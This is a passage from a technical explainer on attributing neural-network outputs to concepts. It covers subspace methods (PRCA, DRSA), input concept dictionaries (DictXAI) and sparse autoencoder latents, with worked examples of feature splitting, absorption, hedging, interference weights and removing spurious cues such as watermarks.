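If concepts do not line up with channels, a developer can look for a rotation of the layer's axes that separates them. Chormai and colleagues insert a *virtual layer* that rotates the activations $a$ into new coordinates and back again. The rotation is an orthogonal matrix $U$, whose columns they divide into $K$ blocks, one for each intended concept:

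$$U = (U_1 \,|\, \dots \,|\, U_K), \qquad h_k = U_k^{\top} a, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k h_k = U U^{\top} a = a$$

Each block $U_k$ spans a subspace of the layer, and $h_k$ holds the coordinates of the activations in that subspace. Since the second step undoes the first, the model's output stays the same.

The relevance of a subspace also depends on how the output responds to the activations. The *context vector* $c$ describes this response. For gradient times input, $c$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, and for integrated gradients it is the average gradient along the path. For LRP, $c_j$ is the neuron's relevance divided by its activation, $R_j / a_j$, or 0 if the neuron is inactive. In all three cases neuron $j$ has the relevance $a_j c_j$, and subspace $k$ has the relevance

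$$R_k = (U_k^{\top} a)^{\top} (U_k^{\top} c)$$

This is again the product of activation and response, but restricted to one subspace. Shapley values do not have this form, so Chormai and colleagues calculate them for the layer's channels and use an LRP rule to divide them among the subspaces.

The subspace scores add up to the same total as the neuron scores, because $U U^{\top}$ is the identity matrix:

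$$\sum_k R_k = a^{\top} U U^{\top} c = a^{\top} c = \sum_j R_j$$

For LRP and gradient times input, the heatmaps of the subspaces also add up to the standard heatmap at every pixel, under some assumptions about the model. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, Chormai and colleagues use an approximation to limit the computation. The overall total is still correct, but the subspace values at a single pixel may not add up to that pixel's standard score.

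The rider and the tag from the first example in this text show the effect of the rotation. The layer had the activations $(4, 2)$, and the "horse" score equalled the first unit, so $c = (1, 0)$. The rider had the direction $(1, 1)$ and the tag the direction $(1, -1)$. Scaling these directions to length 1 gives the two blocks, and the relevances are

$$R_{\text{rider}} = \frac{4 + 2}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 3, \qquad R_{\text{tag}} = \frac{4 - 2}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1$$

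The attributions to the units were 4 and 0, which hid the tag completely. The rotation recovers both contributions, but only because the directions were known in advance.

### Finding the most relevant directions

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance over a set of pictures, usually from one class. For a subspace with $d$ dimensions, the problem is

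$$\max_{U} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(U^{\top} a)^{\top} (U^{\top} c)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^{\top} U = I_d$$

For a single direction $u$, the relevance is $u^{\top} a \, c^{\top} u$. This number does not change if $a$ and $c$ swap places, so it equals half of $u^{\top} (a c^{\top} + c a^{\top})\, u$. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector of

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[a c^{\top} + c a^{\top}\big]$$

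with the largest eigenvalue, and the best $d$-dimensional subspace is spanned by the $d$ leading eigenvectors. Any standard eigenvalue solver can find them. If $c = a$, the method reduces to principal component analysis (PCA) without centring. PCA looks for directions in which the activations are large, even if the output does not react to them.

PRCA does not separate concepts. For the single picture with activations $(4, 2)$,

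$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the leading eigenvector is about $(0.97, 0.23)$, halfway between the directions of $a$ and $c$. It matches neither the rider nor the tag. Its relevance is 4.24, more than the whole output of 4, and the remaining direction has a relevance of −0.24.

Something similar happens in real networks. For VGG16 with LRP, Chormai and colleagues found an average relevance of 13.6 along the best of 512 directions, compared with 11.5 for the whole layer. That direction collects evidence for the class, and the others contain evidence against it. A developer who deletes a PRCA direction because of its high score may therefore remove most of the model's evidence for the class.

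PRCA can still help clean up a heatmap. Chormai and colleagues made imperceptible changes to 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers that moved the heatmaps towards those of unrelated pictures while leaving the model's output almost unchanged. The part of the heatmap from the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the unrelated one, but the unrelated pattern returned when they included more directions.

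### Separating several concepts

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) searches for all $K$ subspaces at once. It starts from the positive part of each subspace's relevance in picture $n$, $R^{+}_{k,n} = \max(0, R_{k,n})$, and combines these numbers in two steps:

$$\max_{U} \; \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sqrt{P_k} \right)^{2}, \qquad P_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(R^{+}_{k,n}\big)^2}, \qquad U^{\top} U = I$$

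The inner step is a soft maximum over pictures. Two pictures with relevances 4 and 0 give $P_k = 2.83$, while 2 and 2 give only 2, so the method favours subspaces that matter greatly in some pictures and little in others. The outer step is a soft minimum over subspaces, which discourages putting all the relevance into one subspace. For example, the result is 1 if $P_1 = 4$ and $P_2 = 0$, but 2 if both are 2.

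The problem has no closed-form solution, so Chormai and colleagues start with a random orthogonal matrix, take a gradient step to increase the objective, restore orthogonality with $U \leftarrow U (U^{\top} U)^{-1/2}$, and repeat. For each class they used 10,000 pairs of $a$ and $c$, taken from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images. They ran 5,000 iterations from each of three starting points and kept the best result. This took about ten minutes for a layer with 512 channels.

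DRSA becomes independent component analysis (ICA), which requires independent features, if $c = a$, the activations are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, every subspace has one dimension, and the outer step uses squares instead of square roots. Chormai and colleagues prove this connection and the conservation of relevance, but neither proof guarantees that the subspaces match the concepts. Whether they match depends on the conditions for a unique split.

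The directions found can be slightly wrong even in a tiny example. Suppose one picture contains only the rider, at strength 3, and another contains only the tag, at strength 1. The activations are $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the "horse" score is again the first unit. The objective is highest when the first direction is at about 39 degrees to the first axis, but the rider's direction is at 45 degrees.

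| Picture | Relevance of "rider" subspace | Relevance of "tag" subspace | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider only | 3.29 | −0.29 | 3 |
| Tag only | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |

If the rider and the tag are equally strong, the method finds both directions exactly. If one is stronger than the other, the tag's subspace has negative relevance in a picture without a tag.

### Patch-flipping tests

Chormai and colleagues tested the explanations by removing square patches from pictures in order of relevance. They filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and measured how fast the class score fell. A lower area under the resulting curve means the explanation ranked the important patches earlier.

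For VGG16 with LRP, a heatmap based on a single PRCA direction scored 5.36, while the standard heatmap, which uses the whole layer, scored 5.97. Lower scores mean a better ranking of the patches. The most relevant channel scored 7.67, the first PCA direction 7.92 and a random direction 9.28. PRCA also beat the standard heatmap for a second version of VGG16 with LRP, but it did slightly worse than the standard heatmap in the other four combinations of model and attribution method.

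To test DRSA, they split each explanation into four subspaces and removed the top patches of all four heatmaps at the same time. The table shows the results with LRP for three models. DSA is a version of DRSA that replaces the context vector with the activations, so it does not take into account how the model responds.

| Split | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
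| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| DSA | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

The comparison with no split overstates the benefit of DRSA, because four heatmaps can remove more patches per step than one. Random subspaces alone produce 1.90 of the 3.16 points by which DRSA improves the VGG16 score. Including the model's response helped in VGG16 but made no difference in NFNet-F0, a more recent network. In ResNet18, the improvement over DSA was smaller than the largest error bar.

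Concepts also do better in this test when they lie in different parts of the picture. Zebras did best among the 50 classes, with separate heatmaps for the body, the legs and the top of the body. A copyright tag printed over a hurdle occupies the same patches as the hurdle, so a low score in this test doesn't show that DRSA can separate the two.

### A watermark on pictures of cartons

Chormai and colleagues also used DRSA to change a model's predictions. Many "carton" pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. VGG16 had learned to use this watermark as evidence for "carton". They split the evidence into four subspaces and looked at a few example pictures, where the heatmap of the fourth subspace clearly highlighted the characters.

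They compared this result with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the method that revealed the four strategies behind the "horse" class. SpRAy computes a standard heatmap for every picture, reduces its resolution and clusters the heatmaps. A person then looks at examples from each cluster. The method works best when a spurious feature always appears in the same place, because the clusters depend on where the relevance lies. It can also fail when very few pictures contain the feature, which matters when retraining a model.

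For the comparison, the researchers labelled 100 further "carton" pictures by hand, of which 42 had a watermark. The relevance of the fourth subspace separated the watermarked pictures from the others with an AUROC of 0.909. The best of four SpRAy clusters reached 0.842, with distance from the cluster's centre as the score. With only 100 pictures, some of this difference may be due to chance. The watermarks were usually in the middle of the picture, which suits SpRAy, so DRSA's advantage might be larger for marks whose position varies more.

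#### Subtracting the watermark's relevance

Correcting the "carton" score by subtracting the relevance of the watermark's subspace would also remove the legitimate evidence, especially negative evidence, that remained in the subspace. In the rider example, the tag's subspace has a relevance of −0.29 when the picture has no tag, so subtracting it raises the "horse" score from 3 to 3.29.

Chormai and colleagues therefore subtracted only the excess over the average for "carton" training pictures:

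$$f_{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0, \; R_4(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_4]\big)$$

If the average is 2 and a watermarked picture of a crate has $R_4 = 5$, the correction lowers its "carton" score by 3. If $R_4$ is 1 or −1, the score stays the same. This preserves legitimate evidence, but also any watermark evidence up to the average.

The test used pictures of cartons and of four classes that VGG16 often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding watermarks to 25% of the pictures without cartons lowered the model's accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points. It helped more when half of the pictures without cartons had watermarks. The corrected model did as well as the uncorrected one on the original pictures.

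Retraining the last layer on pictures with added watermarks recovered 4.8 points. For this, the developer has to isolate the watermark and paste it onto other pictures, which is harder to do with a spurious feature that is interwoven with the object. DRSA needs neither labels nor new pictures, but a person still has to recognise which subspace is spurious.

The subtraction changes only the "carton" score, so it can't damage the recognition of a puma's whiskers in the way that deleting a shared channel could. But the weights stay the same, so the developer has to calculate an attribution for every prediction. Subtracting a subspace's relevance can also have a different effect from ablating the subspace when features interact. The evidence for this correction is the measured gain in accuracy.

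### Choosing the layer, the number of subspaces and their directions

The right layer depends on the feature. Early layers tend to encode textures and parts, while later ones encode objects and scenes. Chormai and colleagues used labelled pictures to match channels of VGG16 to kinds of object. They found matches for ten kinds in the layer they used for DRSA and for 31 in a later layer. A watermark consists of strokes, so a middle layer is a reasonable place to look for it. If no subspace highlights the feature in pictures that contain it, the developer should try another layer.

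DRSA generally did better than DSA in three layers and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 subspaces. This supports the method, but it doesn't tell a developer which settings to choose. One measure that can help compares the heatmaps of the subspaces:

$$\text{separability} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_p \max_k R_{pk} - \max_k \sum_p R_{pk} \right]$$

The score is 0 if all heatmaps are the same and rises when they highlight different pixels. For VGG16 with LRP, it was 7.2 with DRSA, 5.0 with DSA and 2.2 with random subspaces. There may be too many subspaces if two of them highlight the same pixels in picture after picture, and too few if the example pictures for one subspace show unrelated things. Like patch flipping, however, the score penalizes different concepts that appear in the same place.

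The number of concepts also varies between classes. When Chormai and colleagues trained eight subspaces on six kinds of butterfly, one kind matched a single subspace and another matched three. One subspace represented white dots, which helped the model recognise monarchs and admirals, so removing it from the activations would have affected both.

Orthogonality is the most restrictive choice, since a model may store its features along overlapping directions. In the earlier example, the features $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ were both active at strength 1, giving the activations $(1.6, 0.8)$. The output weights $(2, -1)$ serve as the context vector. If DRSA chose $f_1$ as its first direction, the second would have to be $(0, 1)$, and the split would give the same mixed scores as an attribution to the two neurons.

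Chormai and colleagues adapt the virtual layer to non-orthogonal directions when they compare DRSA with a method based on labelled concepts. They put one concept vector in each column of a matrix $V$ and use its pseudo-inverse $V^{+}$, which exists even if $V$ is not square. Their concept vectors are the weights of classifiers, so they measure each concept with its own vector and use the matching row of $V^{+}$ to pass it on. If the vectors are instead the directions in which the model stores the features, one must measure each feature with the matching row of $V^{+}$ and use its own vector to pass it on.

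| Treatment of $f_1$ and $f_2$ | First relevance | Second relevance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal split starting with $f_1$ | 3.2 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| Storage directions (correct here) | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Classifier weights | 4.4 | −2 | 2.4 |

In all three versions, the relevances sum to the model's output, so checking the total cannot expose a wrong choice. A developer can instead add one feature to an input and check whether only that feature's relevance changes. If pasting a watermark onto a picture noticeably changes the relevance of several subspaces, either the split still mixes features or the features interact.

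### Concept dictionaries in the input

Subspaces of a hidden layer belong to one particular model. A developer who trains a new model has to find them again. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, define concepts in the input instead. Their method, DictXAI, uses a dictionary of elements $d_j$ of the same size as the input, such as short strokes for pictures of digits. For each input $x$, it looks for a few elements that add up to nearly the same picture:

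$$\min_{\alpha} \; \frac{1}{2} \Big\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j - x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} |\alpha_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most of the strengths $\alpha_j$ at zero. An additional element holds whatever the others fail to reproduce, so the model receives exactly the original input. An attribution method then divides the model's output among the elements. With LRP, each element receives a share of every pixel's relevance proportional to its contribution to that pixel's value. For example, if a pixel has a value of 1, with 0.7 from a watermark element and 0.3 from a stroke element, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.4 for the watermark and 0.6 for the stroke.

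A dictionary's elements can come from training data, a mathematical formula or laboratory measurements. For handwritten digits, a learned dictionary of 800 elements reproduced pictures with a mean squared error of 0.017. A dictionary of about 10,000 striped patches calculated from a formula had a higher error of 0.032, but each patch has a known position, width and angle, which makes the explanation easier to read.

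#### Why some bases leave pixel scores ambiguous

A basis can give each concept a clear total relevance and still leave open which pixels it belongs to. Schnake and colleagues show this for the Fourier basis, which describes a picture as a sum of waves $u_j$. Suppose the relevance of pixel $i$ is $x_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the model's response to the pixel. Writing the picture as a sum of waves splits the total relevance into terms of the form

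$$R_{i i' j} = [u_j]_i \, [u_j]_{i'} \, x_{i'} \, c_i$$

Each term involves two pixels. Pixel $i'$ contributes its value to the strength of the wave, and pixel $i$ is where the model responds to the wave. Either could receive the relevance.

For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, $x = (3, 1)$, and a model outputs the first pixel, so $c = (1, 0)$. The waves are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and their relevances are 2 and 1.

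| Pixel that receives the relevance | Wave 1, pixel 1 | Wave 1, pixel 2 | Wave 2, pixel 1 | Wave 2, pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model responds ($i$) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Where the value comes from ($i'$) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Half to each | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Every row has the same totals for both waves and both pixels, so conservation doesn't determine which split to use. Schnake and colleagues use the equal split when they need a heatmap for each wave. The same choice arises in a hidden layer with DRSA, which uses the split in the second row and traces a subspace's relevance back to the neurons that supply its value.

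With a dictionary, the joint score is $\alpha_j [d_j]_i c_i$, which involves only one pixel. This works because DictXAI treats the strengths $\alpha_j$ as given, although changing a pixel would also change the strengths. If the dictionary has more elements than the input has pixels, several sets of strengths may fit the same picture.

#### Removing a watermark from the training data

Because the elements are parts of the input, a developer can delete a spurious one from the data and train any model on the result. Schnake and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added a watermark (a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature) to every training picture of a 6 and learned a dictionary of 400 elements from these pictures. They ranked the elements by how much of their relevance fell inside a mask marking the watermark's location, then removed the highest-ranked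 ones from the pictures. In the main text they report training a new model on the cleaned data, but in the supplement they describe training the existing model further.

On test pictures where the watermark appeared equally often with all digits, the resulting models came within 0.7 percentage points of a model given the same further training on pictures without watermarks. The best results required removing 2.8% of the elements for the stripe, 5.8% for the dotted line and 1.0% for the signature. The corresponding figures were 7.5%, 9.6% and 5.7% for removing individual pixels chosen by LRP, which left grey areas in the pictures. Removing waves or larger patches did not improve on the original model for the stripe or the dotted line.

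A developer would probably get worse results, because the experiment used the watermark's exact location and the reported optimum was the best point on the test curve. The further training also used test pictures, and it is unclear from the supplement whether the final evaluation used different digits. The comparison left out CRP because it cannot remove a concept from the input, and also left out DRSA.

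Schnake and colleagues also used DictXAI to predict how a model would react to a change in its input. They trained a network to distinguish short from long QRS complexes, the spikes in a heart recording that mark the contraction of the main chambers. The dictionary contained 300,000 waveforms of different widths and positions. The relevances suggested that the network detected long spikes and predicted "short" whenever it found none. If so, noise that hid the spikes should push the prediction towards "short". Moderate noise had this effect, but extreme noise reversed it. A noisy recording could make a patient's slow conduction look normal.

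Schnake and colleagues expect difficulties with larger inputs, because the number of elements needed for fine distinctions can grow exponentially with the input's dimensions. The method also requires inputs of a fixed size, so it does not yet work directly on text or pictures of varying sizes.

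## Splitting an attribution with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary for a hidden layer, much as DictXAI uses one for the input. Unlike DRSA's subspaces, its latents can overlap and far outnumber the layer's dimensions. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models. They attribute an output to latents instead of neurons, then ablate the latents that seem responsible for an unwanted behaviour.

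### Training and attribution

The encoder of an SAE turns a layer's activations $a$ into a strength $z_i$ for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction $v_i$ by its strength and adds up the results:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_i z_i v_i + b$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

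*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the penalty makes latents compete, because a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than its strength adds to the penalty. TopK SAEs don't use this penalty. They keep the $k$ largest positive encoder scores and set all other strengths to zero.

The reconstruction is almost never exact. What the latents miss is an error vector $\varepsilon$, so the activations are $a = \sum_i z_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$. By the chain rule, activation times gradient gives latent $i$ and the error the relevances

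$$R_i = z_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = z_i \,\big(v_i \cdot \nabla F(a)\big), \qquad R_\varepsilon = \varepsilon \cdot \nabla F(a)$$

In the earlier example, the overlapping features $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ are both active at strength 1, and the output weights $(2, -1)$ give an output of 2.4. Even if an SAE has learned both directions perfectly, with $\lambda = 0.32$ its loss is lowest when both strengths are 0.9 instead of 1, because the penalty is lower for smaller strengths. The relevances are then 1.8 for $f_1$, 0.36 for $f_2$ and 0.24 for the error. Ablating the latent for $f_1$ leaves an output of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.4, because a tenth of $f_1$ is still in the error.

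In real models, the error can be larger. For *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured 6% to 22% for public SAEs on models of the same family. An error that accounts for little of the variance can still greatly affect the output. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed the errors from the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer.

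They therefore treat each error as a unit with its own relevance. This accounts for all of the relevance, but a developer can't inspect an error the way they inspect a latent. If much of the relevance belongs to errors, the SAE's latents don't explain the prediction.

Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of an ablation using either the gradient at the actual activations or integrated gradients with ten points. The plain gradient was accurate in most of the model but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that gradients usually predict the direction of a latent's effect.

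### Removing a spurious cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used SAE attributions to change a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could not learn from the examples which of the two to use. Their method, SHIFT, finds the latents with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's output. A person then judges from each latent's behaviour whether it is relevant to the task, and the researchers ablate those that are not.

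They tested the result on balanced data, where gender no longer predicts profession. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers match gender, so the ideal value is 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons ablated (best-case comparison) | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Latents ablated (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
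| Latents ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier gets wrong most often. The original classifier was right on fewer than a quarter of its cases. Ablating neurons helped much less than ablating latents, which suggests that the neurons mixed gender with profession more than the latents did.

SHIFT needs no examples that separate the two cues, but it does need a person who can recognise the unwanted one. Gender is easy to recognise in a description of a latent, but a subtler cue might not be. SAEs have also done less well in later comparisons with simpler methods. *Feature Hedging* cites one study in which SAEs were worse than other methods at both detecting and steering concepts, and another in which they were worse than linear probes at detecting concepts, even when the probes had very few training examples.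 These studies concern detection and steering, so they do not overturn the result on professions, but they suggest that latents may not represent concepts cleanly.

### How features mix again

#### One feature in several latents

A feature that has one latent in a small SAE often splits into several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". Ablating the first would leave the model's use of capital "L" unchanged, and a developer who chose that latent from a few lowercase examples would not notice.

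To detect splitting, researchers train a classifier for the concept on the best single latent, then add more latents one at a time. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a split when an additional latent raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. A developer can use the same test to choose which latents to ablate together. *C$^{2}$R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) describes splitting in large dictionaries as pervasive and traces it to training that treats each example separately, so nothing forces the SAE to use the same latent for the same feature across examples.

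#### A general feature absorbed by a special one

Splitting is fairly harmless if the parts are easy to find. Absorption is harder to notice, because a latent seems to represent a general feature but fails to respond in some cases, where a more specific latent responds instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, that responded to most such words but not to "short", which had its own latent.

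The direction of the "short" latent had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so the component's contribution was similar. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

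This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a special feature $f_s$ occurs only together with a general feature $f_g$, and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If each feature has its own latent, the penalty for the input $f_g + f_s$ is $2\lambda$. A single latent along $f_g + f_s$ reconstructs the same input with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. In a small experiment with four features, Chanin and colleagues obtained exactly this solution when one feature depended on another, but all four latents were correct when the features were independent.

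An image classifier might use any printed text as evidence for "horse", contributing 2, and copyright tags as further evidence, contributing 1. Every tag is also text. After absorption, the latents have the following relevances.

| Picture | "Text" latent | "Tag" latent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no tag | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Text in the form of a tag | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the developer ablates the "text" latent to stop the model from using text, tagged pictures keep their full score of 3. Ablating the "tag" latent to remove only the tag also removes the evidence from text, and the score falls to 0.

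Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The measured rate depends on how absorption is defined. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts full absorption only if all the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the concept's component in the activations. It also reports partial absorption, in which other latents compensate for a main latent that is active but too weak. Ablating the main latent would miss part of the feature in these cases too.

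For an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues report absorption rates below 10% for the rare letters Q, J and X, similar to or lower than the rates for common letters such as C and S. But their training method includes a correction for absorption, so an ordinary SAE may have higher rates. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) finds higher absorption scores in SAEs with few active latents. First letters are also unusually easy to test, because the correct answer is known for every word. Rates for gender or watermarks could be different.

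#### Several features in one latent

Making the SAE smaller reduces absorption but mixes features in a different way. If a feature has no latent of its own, training may add part of it to the latent of a related feature, which *Feature Hedging* calls hedging. A higher sparsity penalty can prevent hedging if the two features also occur separately, but not if one occurs only with the other.

For example, let $f_1$ occur alone in 30% of inputs and together with $f_2$ in another 10%, with the two directions at right angles. The SAE has a single latent, whose direction is at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the average squared error is

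$$0.3 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is 0.100 when the latent represents $f_1$ alone, but only 0.070 when the latent is tilted 17 degrees from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. Training therefore favours a latent that mixes the two features. On an input with both features, ablating this latent subtracts 1.19 of $f_1$, which is too much, and 0.36 of $f_2$, which the developer wanted to keep.

*Feature Hedging* measures the effect in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing the training. If the old latents were mixtures, their directions should shift along the new ones as the new latents take over the mixed-in features. The study compares this shift with the shift along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, but it did not reach zero even in the largest SAE, which had 65,536. The measure averages the mixing across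 latents, so it does not show what share of them would damage another feature if ablated.

An SAE may also merge whole families of features even when it has room for all of them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear. Each feature consists of a shared "fruit" direction and an individual part of length $\alpha$. Suppose $k$ of them are active and the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$ and reconstruct everything. One shared latent costs $\lambda$ but misses the individual parts, which adds an error of $k\alpha^2$ if these are at right angles. The shared latent is cheaper when

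$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three fruits, the threshold is 0.375. In synthetic data, the change occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general latent replaces the special ones. Ablating the general latent to remove "apple" removes what apples share with bananas and pears, but leaves the part specific to apples in the error.

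Matryoshka SAEs partly remedy absorption. They require the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group, and so on, which encourages the early latents to represent general features completely. But the first groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, and *Feature Hedging* finds more hedging in them. Weighting the groups differently in training improves the balance between absorption and hedging but doesn't eliminate either.

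Because of these three kinds of mixing, a developer should check an ablation on examples of the concept that they did not use to select the latent. For "starts with S", these would include many different words, some capitalised.

### Interference weights

Even if all latents were correct, the connections between them could still be mixed. Researchers study these connections with *attribution graphs*, which have a node for each latent active on one input and an edge for each latent's contribution to a latent in a later layer or to the output. An edge might show that the latent for a copyright tag raised the "horse" score for one picture. To find out whether the tag does so in general, a developer has to look at the weights that connect the latents.

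Two layers that store features in superposition also have to store the connections between them in superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show the consequences for a model that only has to copy each feature. Consider the five features from the earlier example, with directions of length 1 that fan out evenly in a plane. In an ideal copying model, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the other four. But all five pass through two dimensions, so the actual weight between features $i$ and $j$ is

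$$U_{ij} = W_i \cdot W_j$$

This is 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the remaining two. The unwanted values are interference weights. They follow from the exact directions of all five features, so a better SAE would not remove them.

Interference weights have real effects, since activating one feature changes the input to the others. But the model performs no worse without them, and often better. Olah and colleagues therefore consider two definitions of interference weights. One compares each weight with the weight an ideal model without superposition would have. The other measures how much the model's loss changes when the weight is ablated.

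Neither definition is practical for a large model, because ten million latents have $10^{14}$ ordered pairs and each pair would need its own test. Discarding small weights takes little compute but is unreliable, because useful and interfering weights can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues found this overlap in a toy model they trained with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They point to a similar overlap in a real one-layer language model, for a latent that responds to base64 text.

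An attribution graph avoids most of this problem because it covers only the few latents that are active on one input. The same restriction limits what we can learn from it about other inputs. An edge from the tag to "horse" may come from a connection that helps the model classify horses, or from two directions that happen to overlap. Training a second model with a different random seed can help distinguish these cases, because in the toy models useful weights agreed between seeds while interference weights did not.

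Olah and colleagues present the note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They think alignment research may be able to ignore interference weights, but they are not convinced. A developer who ablates a feature has less reason to ignore these weights, because ablation also removes the feature's unintended effects on everything its direction overlaps with.

#### Learning which weights matter

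*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used this toy model to test MAttr, a method that learns an attribution score for every component by training. At each training step, MAttr draws a random number $k$, uses the scores to keep about $k$ components, and partly or completely replaces the others. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss of the altered model. Because $k$ varies, the top ten components in the final ranking should work well together, and so should the top hundred.

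MAttr produces a ranking and optimises the task directly, rather than calculating each component's share of the output. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore don't apply to it.

For the test, they generated outputs from a known 128 × 128 weight matrix and trained a model to reproduce them through a 16-dimensional layer. Unlike in the original set-up, they kept the projection into that layer fixed during training, which reproduced the reported behaviour more consistently. They then compared MAttr with the shortcuts that Olah and colleagues proposed, such as the size of a weight and how often the two features are active together. They also included expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path.

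MAttr and expected gradients did far better than the shortcuts. Expected gradients was best at recovering the weights of the known matrix, but MAttr gave the best results when all but the highest-ranked weights were set to zero. With a suitable selection, the loss was lower than the full trained model's, because some of the discarded weights had been raising it.

These results favour different methods for different purposes. A weight can lower the loss without belonging to the known matrix, for instance because it compensates for another interference weight. Such a weight is worth keeping in a smaller model but would mislead someone who wants to know what the model is meant to compute. The toy model has only 16,384 weights between features, and the researchers knew the correct ones, so the experiment does not show how well either method would separate interference weights from the rest among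 millions of latents.

### Predicting which latents an intervention activates

An attribution graph can also be wrong about the input it was built for. It uses gradients to predict the effect of an intervention and assumes that the same latents stay active afterwards. In a TopK SAE, a small change in the encoder scores can replace one selected latent with another. In the invented example below, the SAE keeps the two highest-scoring of three latents.

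| Latent | Score before | Score after | Strength before | Graph's prediction | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

The scores change by at most 0.04, but the strengths of B and C change by about half a unit. The graph shows almost none of this, although it predicts the score of B correctly.

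Li measured how often this happens in five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, with each pair covering two successive layers. Setting one latent to zero in the earlier layer changed the selection in the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in strengths. When Li reduced a latent's strength by only a tenth, the selection still changed in 19% to 25% of cases.

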